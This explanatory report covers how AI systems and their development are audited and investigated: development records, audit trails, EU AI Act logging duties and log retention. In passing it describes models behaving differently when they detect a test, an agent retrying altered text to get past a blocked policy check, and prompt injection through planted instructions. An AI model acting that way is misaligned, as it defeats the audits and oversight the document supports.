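# Auditing AI systems and their development, and the powers needed to investigate them

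## What it means to audit or investigate an AI system

An AI audit is a planned, independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An investigation starts from an event or a suspicion, and its purpose is to establish what happened, why, and who was responsible. The systems range from programs that rank job applicants to the general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. Most consist of a model (a large set of numerical parameters that a developer has adjusted by training on data) and the ordinary software around it: standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as a mail client or a database.

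Modern financial auditing dates from the nineteenth century, but AI auditing has no comparable tradition. Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) reports that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves, even as Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes placing outside evaluators inside the leading developers. The terminology is also unsettled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" instead of "audit" because many people think of audits as backward-looking and punitive.

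### Audit, evaluation, auditability, investigation

The general standards on auditing fit AI reasonably well. ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and judging it objectively, to determine how far the audited party meets the criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry reproduces this wording from a 2024 standard. According to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the criteria may come from a published standard, the law or the organisation's own policies. ISO also counts an organisation's audits of itself. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that these internal audits have little credibility with outsiders, partly because companies rarely share the results. The word "audit" on its own is therefore best kept for an examination by an independent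 party.

An audit's findings depend as much on its criteria as on its evidence. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica found racial bias when it compared how often the program wrongly flagged people of different races who did not go on to reoffend. The program's developer replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The two sides applied different tests of fairness to the same records, and more data could not have settled which test was right.

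An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and produces a measurement. An audit draws on evaluations, but also on documents, logs and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes verification, which it defines as confirming one specific claim, such as the amount of computing that went into a training run.

An AI system is auditable if the system and its records make a complete and reliable audit possible. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how it reaches its outputs. An auditor may be able to check that a system complies with a rule without understanding the model's inner workings, provided that the right records exist. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes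 three possible results when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not sufficient to decide. If the log lacks a field that the rule depends on, no number of other entries can make up for it.

Nian and colleagues also give the example of a company's AI agent (a model that can operate software by itself) that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. If testers had given the same agent several hundred mock tasks months earlier and counted the leaks, that would have been an evaluation. If an outside firm had then used sampled records and interviews to check whether the company followed its rule that a person must approve every email containing customer data, that would have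 been an audit. The inquiry into this one email that begins with the recipient's complaint is an investigation.

Whether an investigation succeeds depends on how auditable the system is. For example, an agent might draft an email to a customer that a policy check blocks, then try again with altered text, which a person approves. If the log holds only the customer's query and the final email, the investigator cannot tell whether the first draft passed the check or the agent got round the rule by retrying.

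### From raw data to a running product

A dispute about an AI system often concerns one step in its development. The development pipeline begins with data. Staff collect text, images or records from the web, the developer's own products and vendors, and contractors label some of it. People may later argue about where the data came from, whether the developer had the right to use it, which groups it represents badly, or whether someone planted harmful examples in it. The documents that would settle such arguments often lack detail. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to regard documenting their data as time-consuming and optional, and they identify inaccurate labelling as a particular problem in datasets from outside vendors.

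Engineers then train the model, often on a cloud provider's computers. The training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors, and the engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. One long run produces general ability. In shorter runs afterwards, human raters or automatic graders reward some answers over others, which shapes how the model responds to users. People may later dispute what the developer chose to reward, how much computing it used, and which checkpoint became the product.

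Next, the developer's own staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test the model. Disputes about testing tend to concern omissions: which version the testers had, which filters were switched on, and whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives enough detail to answer these questions. Managers then decide whether to release the model. Investigators may want to know what the managers had read by then, and whether a launch date had put pressure on the safety team to sign off early. Some models are only used internally by the developer's employees, and these can do harm too.

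Development seldom ends at release. A second company may train the model further, connect it to its own databases and sell the result, and a third may use that product on its customers or staff. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024 with duties that apply in stages, calls the party that places a system on the market the provider and the party that uses it the deployer. When something goes wrong, each can blame the other's component. The developer also keeps replacing models, filters and instructions, so the parties may even disagree about which version was running at a given time.

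### Liability, safety and security

The leaked email can set off three different inquiries, and proof that is good enough for one of them may be useless in another.

The customer whose details leaked will ask whether the system caused the harm and who is liable for it. Insurers will ask the same, and a court may have to decide. The claimant must show that they were harmed and that the system caused it, and usually also that somebody was careless or that the product was defective. In common-law countries, a civil claimant must show that the case is more likely true than not (the "balance of probabilities" in England, the "preponderance of the evidence" in the United States). A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. German civil courts formally require the judge to be firmly convinced, which is more than finding the claim likely. An evaluation alone will seldom meet any of these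 standards, because finding that an agent leaked data in, say, two per cent of tests does not establish how this particular email came about.

Finding who is responsible for an incident can be harder than finding its cause. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the user through the agent, an add-on "skill" and a tool to an outside service. In one of their cases, the log records that Agent B called the service but not that Agent A had delegated the task to it, so an investigator can't trace the request back to its origin. It is also unsettled who in such a chain should be liable. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a discussion paper on this question in May 2026, which is not legislation. A law-firm summary, Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, describes the paper's aim as a preliminary understanding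 of liability in private law.

Before any accident, regulators, insurers, prospective customers and the developer itself want to know whether an AI system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power answer this question with a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers have proposed safety cases for AI too. Lawyers and journalists may also use "safety case" to mean a lawsuit or a regulator's proceedings about safety. "Dispute" is a better word for these, especially because the developer's safety case may be used as evidence in them.

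No fixed legal threshold governs how certain an answer about safety must be; it depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be. Auditors in other industries speak of "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI, the highest of which aims to withstand deliberate deception by the developer. None of these levels is a guarantee. Financial auditors have long struggled with what they call the expectations gap, in which the public takes a clean audit to mean that there was no fraud, although the auditor promised only reasonable assurance.

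Aviation has the most developed practice for finding out why a system failed after an accident. Its international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. *Safety Occurrence Investigation* quotes the annex's definition of an investigation as a process "conducted for the purpose of accident prevention", in which investigators gather and analyse information, determine causes and, where appropriate, recommend changes. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the rule that prevention is the sole objective and that the purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability". Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the final report, due within 12 months if possible, sets out findings, causes or contributing factors,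 and recommendations. An investigator can therefore recommend a repair based on a contributing factor that would not be enough to win a lawsuit. Consistent with this, the US National Transportation Safety Board reports a "probable cause".

Auditing security means finding out who could reach or alter the model, its data and the machines it runs on. The developer's security staff, large customers and governments want to know this, and a defendant who suspects an intruder may too. An auditor has to establish which people and programs had access, whether any of them used it improperly, and whether the running model is the one the developer approved. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies (those at or near the state of the art) have had research-related intellectual property stolen. They add that an auditor can learn little from a well-defended public product about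 the place where the company stores the model's parameters, and that a thief who copies the parameters can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

Hired testers who break into a system prove that it has a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that they did not get in with the skill and time they had. A more capable attacker might still succeed. A favourable finding should therefore describe who tried to break in and how much effort they made.

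The questions also overlap. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, which is called prompt injection. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on securing agents of this kind, points out that such an attack is difficult to tell from a harmful malfunction afterwards without a trace of the agent's decisions. If an outsider had planted a sentence in the customer records, the leaked email resulted from an attack, which changes both the repair and the list of possible defendants.

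### Why accounts and aircraft are easier

A financial auditor can trace a figure to an invoice, and a crash investigator can often trace a failure to a part and its maintenance history. An AI model's behaviour can't be traced to a single place in this way, because it results from training and is distributed across billions of parameters. An auditor can learn from the source code how the developer trained the model, but very little about what the model will do. When Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, they were running software that engineers had written and investigators could find. A trained model can also behave differently when tested, even though no one wrote code that makes it do so.

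There is some evidence that models respond differently depending on who they are told the user is. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the stated identity of the user. According to Krywko, answers to supposed employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average. Auditors should worry more that some older models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning text, while Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt says this is no longer visible in newer ones. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors must also sample the model in ordinary use, where nothing marks the session as a test. Steinhardt objects that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, because samples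 from real use can show whether a test was representative but cannot replace the test.

Outputs also vary between runs because most deployed models choose each piece of text partly at random. The same request can produce a harmless answer on one run and a damaging one on the next, so re-running the leaked-email task once and getting a proper email would prove almost nothing. If a fault occurs independently in one run in a thousand, a hundred test runs will miss it about nine times in ten.

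An AI product may also change weekly, whereas a company closes its books at the end of the year and a manufacturer needs approval to make a major change to a certified aircraft design. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the model's parameters stay the same. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models can be enough to cause this, which they call configuration drift. The same problem arises when an auditor tests a trial set-up and assumes that customers have the same one.

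A typical AI product has no equivalent of the aircraft manufacturer, which holds the certificate for the whole design even though hundreds of suppliers contribute to the aircraft. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, find that developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility for managing the risks of agents, and that no single one of them can ensure that an agent is reliable or secure. The evidence an auditor needs is therefore held by several companies, some of which have no contract with the auditor's client. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a firm building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

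Few people can do all this work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that a role with no counterpart on the audit team "can't be audited". AI now fills some of those roles. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so an auditor may find that the model was checked by another model, which will also have to be examined.

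## Records of how a model was made

An outsider can test a finished model at any time, but can learn how the developer made it only from records kept during development. Most developers already have many such records. Experiment-tracking software stores settings and scores, a code repository stores each version of the program, and tickets and email threads record decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live, who approved it or why someone changed it, because these records are scattered or incomplete. Their examples, from a bank and a health system, are invented, so the paper does not establish how common the problem is.

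### What each step should leave behind

For each source of training data, the developer should record where the material came from, how staff collected it and which licence or restriction covers it. The developer should record the filters just as carefully, because the model learns only from what remains after engineers remove duplicates and unwanted content. Each round of collecting and filtering should produce a numbered dataset version that nobody edits afterwards. If engineers add documents later, they should create a new version, because otherwise the version named in the training record may no longer match the data used in training.

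The record of a training run should give the dataset version, the code version, the starting model and the settings, including the random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices). Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are large, so a developer may reasonably delete most of them, but it should keep those it tested or released and list the rest. An investigator can ask two checkpoints the same questions to narrow down when a fault appeared, which is not possible with only a written description of the run.

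Where human raters shaped the model's behaviour, the developer should keep the instructions they were given, their rankings, and the reward model, a second model that learns from those rankings to score answers during training. Ojewale and colleagues would add a list of the later runs that used each of these. Where a program does the grading, its code defines what counts as a good answer, so it needs a version number too. For example, a grader that scores customer-service answers higher when the conversation ends quickly might explain why a model dismisses complaints.

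Test records should identify the version tested, the questions and scoring scripts, and the limitations the testers knew about. They should also include abandoned tests and those the model failed. If an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing a noisy safety test and the developer runs the test ten times, the model has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once. A file that includes only that pass would be accurate but misleading.

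The record of an approval should state who gave it, the evidence they relied on, the permitted uses and any conditions. Developers should record objections just as carefully. If a tester wrote that a launch was premature and a manager went ahead anyway, a court may want to know that the manager had the warning, and the safety team may want to know which warnings turned out to be right.

The developer should record which people and programs could read or change each copy of the model's parameters, and when they did so. Ojewale and colleagues also want to know who could modify a deployed system or restore an earlier version. Without these records, an investigator cannot rule out that someone altered the model between the last test and the release.

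After release, every new version should be traceable to a reason, a new test and an approval. Standing instructions, search indexes, tool definitions and safety filters also need version numbers so that configuration drift can be traced, as Ojewale and colleagues propose. They ask only for enough detail to judge whether a change could explain different behaviour, not for every low-level setting.

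| Record | Type of question | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset sources and licences | Liability | Did the developer have the right to use this material? |
| Filters and labelling | Safety, security | Did harmful or planted examples reach the training run? |
| Code version and run settings | Safety | What changed since the previous run, and can someone repeat it? |
| Checkpoints | Safety, security | When did the fault appear, and is the running model the one that testers examined? |
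| Human feedback and reward definitions | Safety | Which behaviour did the developer reward? |
| Test results, including failed and abandoned tests | Liability, safety | What did the developer know before release? |
| Approvals, waivers and objections | Liability | Who accepted the risk, on what evidence and for which users? |
| Access to the parameters | Security | Who could have copied or altered the model? |
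| Changes after release | Liability, safety | Which company changed the system before the harm occurred? |

### Joining technical records to human decisions

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a single chronological record to which both software and people add entries. They find gaps in two common kinds of documentation. Model cards and datasheets, short published descriptions of a model or dataset, capture one moment and usually have to be compiled by hand. Experiment-tracking tools follow the technical work closely but often leave out who approved a change and why.

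Small add-ons to existing tools produce the technical entries. During training, an add-on makes an entry when a run starts, the program saves a checkpoint or an evaluation finishes. The release system makes one when a version goes live, more users gain access or someone changes the standing instructions. Once the product is in use, the trail can also include summary data about requests, triggered filters and incidents, while the full operating logs stay elsewhere under tighter control.

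People enter their decisions through a form. An approval authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal checks for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for instance that the licences are in order. Each entry gives the responsible person, the reason or statement, any conditions and the supporting documents.

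Shared identifiers link the two halves. A training entry and an approval can carry the same model code, and other codes identify the dataset and the deployment (a particular installation of the model in service). An investigator who searches for a model's code gets its training run, test results and approval in chronological order, and can see whether the approval came before the launch and covered the version that went live. An industry could also add its own rules. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval before any deployment. Each entry also contains a code computed from the previous entry, so that later alterations can be detected.

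Ojewale and colleagues have published a small Python library that implements part of this design. An engineer can attach it to a common type of training script with a few lines of code, and a compliance officer can record an approval without touching the application. This is reasonable evidence that the trail can be built. The paper leaves it to future field studies to test whether developers would use it properly or auditors would find it helpful.

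The design's form also has no entry for an objection or a refusal, so a company that wanted to preserve dissent would have to add one. The trail only partly covers abandoned work. If engineers stop a run halfway, it shows a start with no matching end, which should prompt an auditor to ask about it. The trail doesn't record any training done on a machine without the add-on.

### Tracing one harmful answer

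Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chat assistant. A software company, the provider, built it by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. On 14 March the assistant tells a parent that a six-year-old can take the adult dose of a painkiller, and the child falls ill.

The conversation log gives the time and a deployment code. The provider's records for that deployment show that model version 3.2 was in service on 14 March. Version 3.2 came from fine-tuning run 47, which finished on 2 February, and the record of that run lists dataset version 9. Version 9 added 6,000 telephone helpline transcripts that the provider had bought from a vendor. The provider's filter was supposed to remove every message containing a dose, but it searched for "mg" and the vendor's typists had written "milligrams".

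In an approval dated 9 February, the head of product authorised version 3.2 for use by the chain's own pharmacists, citing a test of 400 questions, none about children. A waiver postponed the tests on children's medicines until 1 April, on the ground that a pharmacist would catch any mistake. An engineer opened the assistant to the public on 20 February, according to the release records, but no approval covers that change.

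The investigators now know the order of events, but Ojewale and colleagues stress that an audit trail does not establish causation. To find the cause, the investigators have to run tests. They might put the parent's question 1,000 times each to versions 3.1 and 3.2, with the same standing instructions. If version 3.1 recommends the adult dose twice and version 3.2 does so 31 times, the fault very probably arrived with the new version. Engineers could then repeat run 47 without the transcripts and test the result to see whether the transcripts caused the fault. They can do this only if they still have the code, the settings, the starting model and the exact data.

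If the record of run 47 listed a folder called "latest" instead of dataset version 9, and engineers had since replaced the folder's contents twice, the investigators could still trace the harmful answer to version 3.2 and run 47, and show that version 3.2 is worse than version 3.1. But nobody could establish whether the helpline transcripts were in the folder on the day of the run, so the investigators could not separate the effect of the transcripts from that of the other data or the settings.

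The family may still have a good claim, because the approval and release records survive, but the provider will struggle to recover any of the money from the vendor. The provider's engineers do not know which data to remove, or whether other models they trained from the same folder have the same fault.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act will make part of this record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems. These include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV sets out its minimum contents. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider must describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. It must explain its main design choices and assumptions,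 what it designed the system to optimise for, how much computing it used and which pre-trained components it took from others. It must also include test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons", and describe relevant changes over the system's life.

Annex IV covers much of the pipeline but has notable gaps. "All test reports" seems to include unfavourable ones, but engineers may never have written a report on a test they abandoned. The annex does not mention checkpoints or require a record of who approved a release or objected to it. It requires a description of the security measures in place, but this would not show who had copied the parameters. A provider could comply with the annex and still be unable to answer several of the questions in the table.

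*Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same period applies to documents on the provider's quality management, its declaration that the system conforms to EU law, and any decisions by notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some systems. Because the period begins at release, a system could still be in use when the duty to keep its documentation ends. If a provider goes bankrupt or closes, national law determines the conditions for keeping its documents available. Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the technical documentation with their other regulatory records.

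None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

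The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without the new documentation, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A recruitment program that reaches private employers in November 2027 might never need an Annex IV file. If its provider redesigns it in 2030, the full duties apply, and staff may have to document decisions their predecessors made years earlier.

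The amendments also let the Commission limit requirements, including Articles 11 and 18, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 on where this applies. Smaller companies get simpler documentation duties, according to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk category despite a listed use must still document that assessment before putting the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

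Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 53, which have applied since 2 August 2025 and which the Omnibus did not postpone. According to the text of Annex XI on artificialintelligenceact.eu, their technical documentation must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and a detailed description of how the provider developed it. Annex XII covers what the provider must tell companies that build on the model. The list on the European Commission's *Annex 12* page includes the type and provenance of the training data where applicable. In the pharmacy case, this would tell the software company in general terms what data the model it bought was trained on, but not necessarily the exact dataset version. The ten-year rule in Article 18 covers only high-risk systems.

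### Objections to keeping so much

The legislators accepted part of the argument about cost. The Omnibus describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected and warns that keeping the original date would have significantly increased implementation costs. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead of their own software modest, but they expect a busy system to generate millions of entries, which nobody can read without further tools. Storing every checkpoint and every copy of the data would be expensive too. The cost objection is much weaker for the small records that link the large ones, such as the dataset version number that was missing in the pharmacy case, which takes up a few characters.

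Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty, especially when the evidence belongs to several companies. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a company publish a signed pointer to an entry in its private trail, along with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a fingerprint of the file. An auditor working for a customer can then confirm that the entry exists and matches the customer's records without seeing its contents. This would help establish which model the software company had received, but someone would still have to read the protected record, under a duty of confidentiality, to find out whether the training data contained pirated books or dangerous medical advice.

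EU law takes this second route. Under the Omnibus, companies facing a decision by the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models and some systems built on them) can see the case file, subject to the protection of business secrets. That protection does not stop the Office from using information it needs to prove an infringement. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason not to make a record, though it can justify limiting who reads it.

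Developers may also fear that an honest record will be used against them. The family's lawyer would like to find the head of product's waiver, and a cautious company might tell its staff to raise such doubts by telephone. The fear is reasonable, but missing records can hurt the company too. The same records show that she approved the assistant only for pharmacists, and without them she could not easily prove that someone else had opened it to the public. The problem is greatest for objections, which are likely to be the most damaging documents and which Annex IV does not require. A company that wants candid warnings from its staff will have to ask for them itself and accept that a court may read them.

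The opposite worry is that companies will write their records afterwards to look good. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. The signatures and dates that Annex IV requires on a report help only if they are honest. An automatic timestamp is better evidence, provided that nobody can tamper with the clock or the audit trail, because an approval entered after the launch will carry the later date. But an entry made on time can still be false, for example if an employee attests that all the licences are in order without having checked any of them.

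*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the ways of checking compliance into controls, which concern procedures and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves or performs. A complete file satisfies a control, but to find out whether the file is true, an auditor has to compare it with evidence that its author did not produce for the file, for example by running the dose filter on a sample of the transcripts or repeating a test on the saved checkpoint. Some providers will not face an outside auditor before launch, because the Act allows certain high-risk systems to go through an internal check instead of an assessment by a notified body.

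## Logs of a system in use

To find out what an AI system did on a particular occasion, an investigator needs logs, the time-stamped records that the system writes automatically as it runs. Development records only show how the provider made the model. The fullest form of log is a transcript, which contains all the inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs from one run. Engineers have long kept logs of ordinary software, mainly to find out why it failed. But an AI system can do serious harm without any such failure. When the office agent leaked customer data by email, an ordinary log would probably have recorded the email as successfully sent.

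### What a log has to hold

Anyone investigating that email must first know which system was running, so the log of every run should give the version of the model and of its configuration, including the filters, the available tools and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). A short code for each is enough, as long as the company also keeps the text that each code refers to, because an entry that reads "system prompt 14" is useless if somebody has deleted prompt 14.

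The log should hold the user's request word for word, along with any material the system retrieved, exactly as the model received it. A link to that material is not enough, because the source may change. If an outsider planted an instruction in a customer record and an employee tidied the record the next morning, the link might no longer show the instruction.

For each tool call, the investigator needs the exact parameters and the result. For an email, these are the address, the full text and the mail server's reply. The log should record the model's output separately, because a filter may change or block it before anyone sees it. It should also record when a filter passes an output as well as when it blocks one, since otherwise nobody can distinguish a filter that cleared the email from one that never ran. If a person stepped in, the log should show who it was, what they decided and what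 was on their screen, because an employee who saw only the subject line didn't really approve the rest of the email.

Programs often share accounts, which makes it hard to tell from a log which one acted. If five agents all log in to the mail server as "office-automation", the server's log cannot show which of them sent an email. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites estimates that software identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations. Each agent needs its own identifier, and each log entry should also name the person the agent acted for.

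The clocks must agree too. Suppose an employee approves the email at 10:00:00 and the agent sends it one second later, but the approval service's clock runs three seconds fast. The combined log will show the email leaving two seconds before the approval, and the company will wrongly appear to have broken its rule that approval comes first. Companies can synchronise their clocks over a network. They should also number the steps of each run, so that the order does not depend on the clocks alone.

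### Long runs, several agents, several companies

A chatbot usually answers in one step, whereas an agent may work for hours and take thousands of steps. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so many agents periodically replace the older part of their history with a summary they write themselves. The log needs both the original history and the summary, because the model works from the summary from then on. If the summary left out the instruction "never include account notes", an investigator who had only the original history would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

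Long runs also make single entries less informative. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that a series of authorised steps can produce a result that nobody authorised. The office agent may have had permission to read customer records and to send email, and the harm came from doing one after the other. An investigator has to be able to follow the whole run, including any part the agent handed to another agent. Each handover therefore needs its own entry, recording the task, the permissions that went with it and the identifiers of both agents.

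The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. The agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as reasoning traces that show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. The deployer should adapt the logging to its own use, protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the records coherent across agents and organisations.

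Reconstructing what an AI agent did is hard when several companies hold the logs. The deployer may hold the employee's request, the model's provider the reasoning text, and an outside service the query that the agent sent it. A shared run identifier, passed along with every request, lets an investigator join the three logs, but only if all three still exist. If the outside service deletes its logs after 30 days and the complaint arrives on day 40, the other two logs can't replace the missing records. The deployer should therefore set a retention period in its contracts before anything goes wrong.

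### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with logs in three places. Article 12, which covers system design, requires that a high-risk system technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. The Act does not list the exact data to log, according to aai-institute's *Record-keeping* page.

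The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Article 12 requires the logs of these systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These records would help someone the system wrongly identified, but they would be much less useful for finding out why it missed a person it should have recognised, because the minimum does not cover inputs that produced no match.

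Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, "of at least six months", unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Financial institutions keep the logs and their technical documentation with their other regulatory records.

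Six months is short compared with the time people have to bring a claim, which in England is usually three years for a personal injury. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" may well mean keeping logs longer when a system's decisions have delayed effects, but the Act doesn't specify how long. An outside service that an agent only queries may be neither provider nor deployer, and would then have no duty under these articles. The company with the office agent would also have no duty under them unless it used the agent for a purpose that the Act treats as high-risk.

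None of these duties applies yet. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives them the same postponed dates as the technical documentation duties, the first in December 2027.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and its catalogue entry still listed it as a final draft in September. A European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, builds on ISO/IEC 24970. Once the European standard is finished and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume that they comply with the articles it covers. Its catalogue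 entry gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the earlier draft of the international standard clause by clause. Under the draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention trigger logging. The information to log includes error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and escalation, along with time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the draft imposes no fixed format. As VDE describes it, the list best covers errors that the system itself detects. A provider that logged little else would record the blocked first draft of an email and the retry that followed, but might not record the text of an email that passed every check and still disclosed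 too much.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

Regulators of vehicles have been much more specific about what a recorder must store.

| Rule | What the recorder stores | How long the data last |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160, event data recorders | Speed, braking and similar readings from about five seconds before a crash | Until a later event overwrites them; the device locks the data if an airbag fires |
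| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Each activation, deactivation, request that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvre, detected collision and severe failure, with the date and time | National law decides; when storage is full, the oldest entries go first |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 63a | Position and time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a fault occurs | Six months, or three years after an accident |

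Of the two UN recorders, the event data recorder shows how the car moved just before the impact, and the recorder for automated lane keeping shows whether the driver or the system was in control. The lane-keeping recorder must also make the software version identifiable. Neither has to store video or data from the car's sensors, so an investigator can learn that the system was driving but may not know why it failed to detect a pedestrian.

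A recorder for automated lane keeping needs very little space. A note in Regulation 157 equates 2,500 time-stamped entries with about six months of use. Its designers could choose so few kinds of event because they knew the main dispute after a crash would be over who was driving. An office agent can cause harm in many more ways, so a list that short would leave out most of what an investigator needs. The German rule is easier to copy. It makes the retention period depend on whether there has been an accident, so records of most drivers' movements are deleted after six months, while accident data are kept long enough to be useful.

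### What to keep, and for how long

Storing every transcript costs little compared with running the model. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and each uses 2 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At about 4 bytes a token, each task takes up 8 megabytes and a day's tasks take up 800 gigabytes. Six months of transcripts come to about 146 terabytes. At two US cents per gigabyte a month, which is near the list price of ordinary cloud storage, the company would pay about $3,000 a month to store them. The tasks use 200 billion tokens a day, so even at ten cents per million tokens, running the model would cost $20,000 a day.

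The real figure could be much lower or higher. Agents reread their earlier text at every step, so a token count taken from a bill may include the same text many times, and compression reduces the storage needed further. Images increase it. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen might save 200 screenshots of half a megabyte each per run, adding 100 megabytes to the 8 megabytes of text. Six months of runs would then take up nearly 2,000 terabytes. Backups, search indexes and staff to manage access also add to the cost.

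To save money, a company might keep only a random sample of runs. This works well for estimating how often something happens, but badly for investigating one event. If the company keeps one run in a hundred, there is a 99 per cent chance that it has deleted the run that sent the leaked email. Even if the same fault had occurred in 50 runs, there would be only about a 40 per cent chance that the sample included any of them. Also keeping every run that triggered an alarm helps, but it would not have preserved the run that sent this email, which triggered none.

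Tiered retention is usually better. The company keeps a small core record of every run for years, containing identifiers, versions, times, tool names, filter decisions and approvals, and deletes the full text sooner. At 5 kilobytes a run, five years of core records for 100,000 daily runs take up less than a terabyte. If a complaint, an alarm or a report from a user arrives before the full transcript is deleted, the company moves the transcript into longer storage. The shorter period should therefore reflect how long people take to notice the harm. Someone may notice a misdirected email the next day, but a job applicant may need months to suspect that a program rejected her unfairly.

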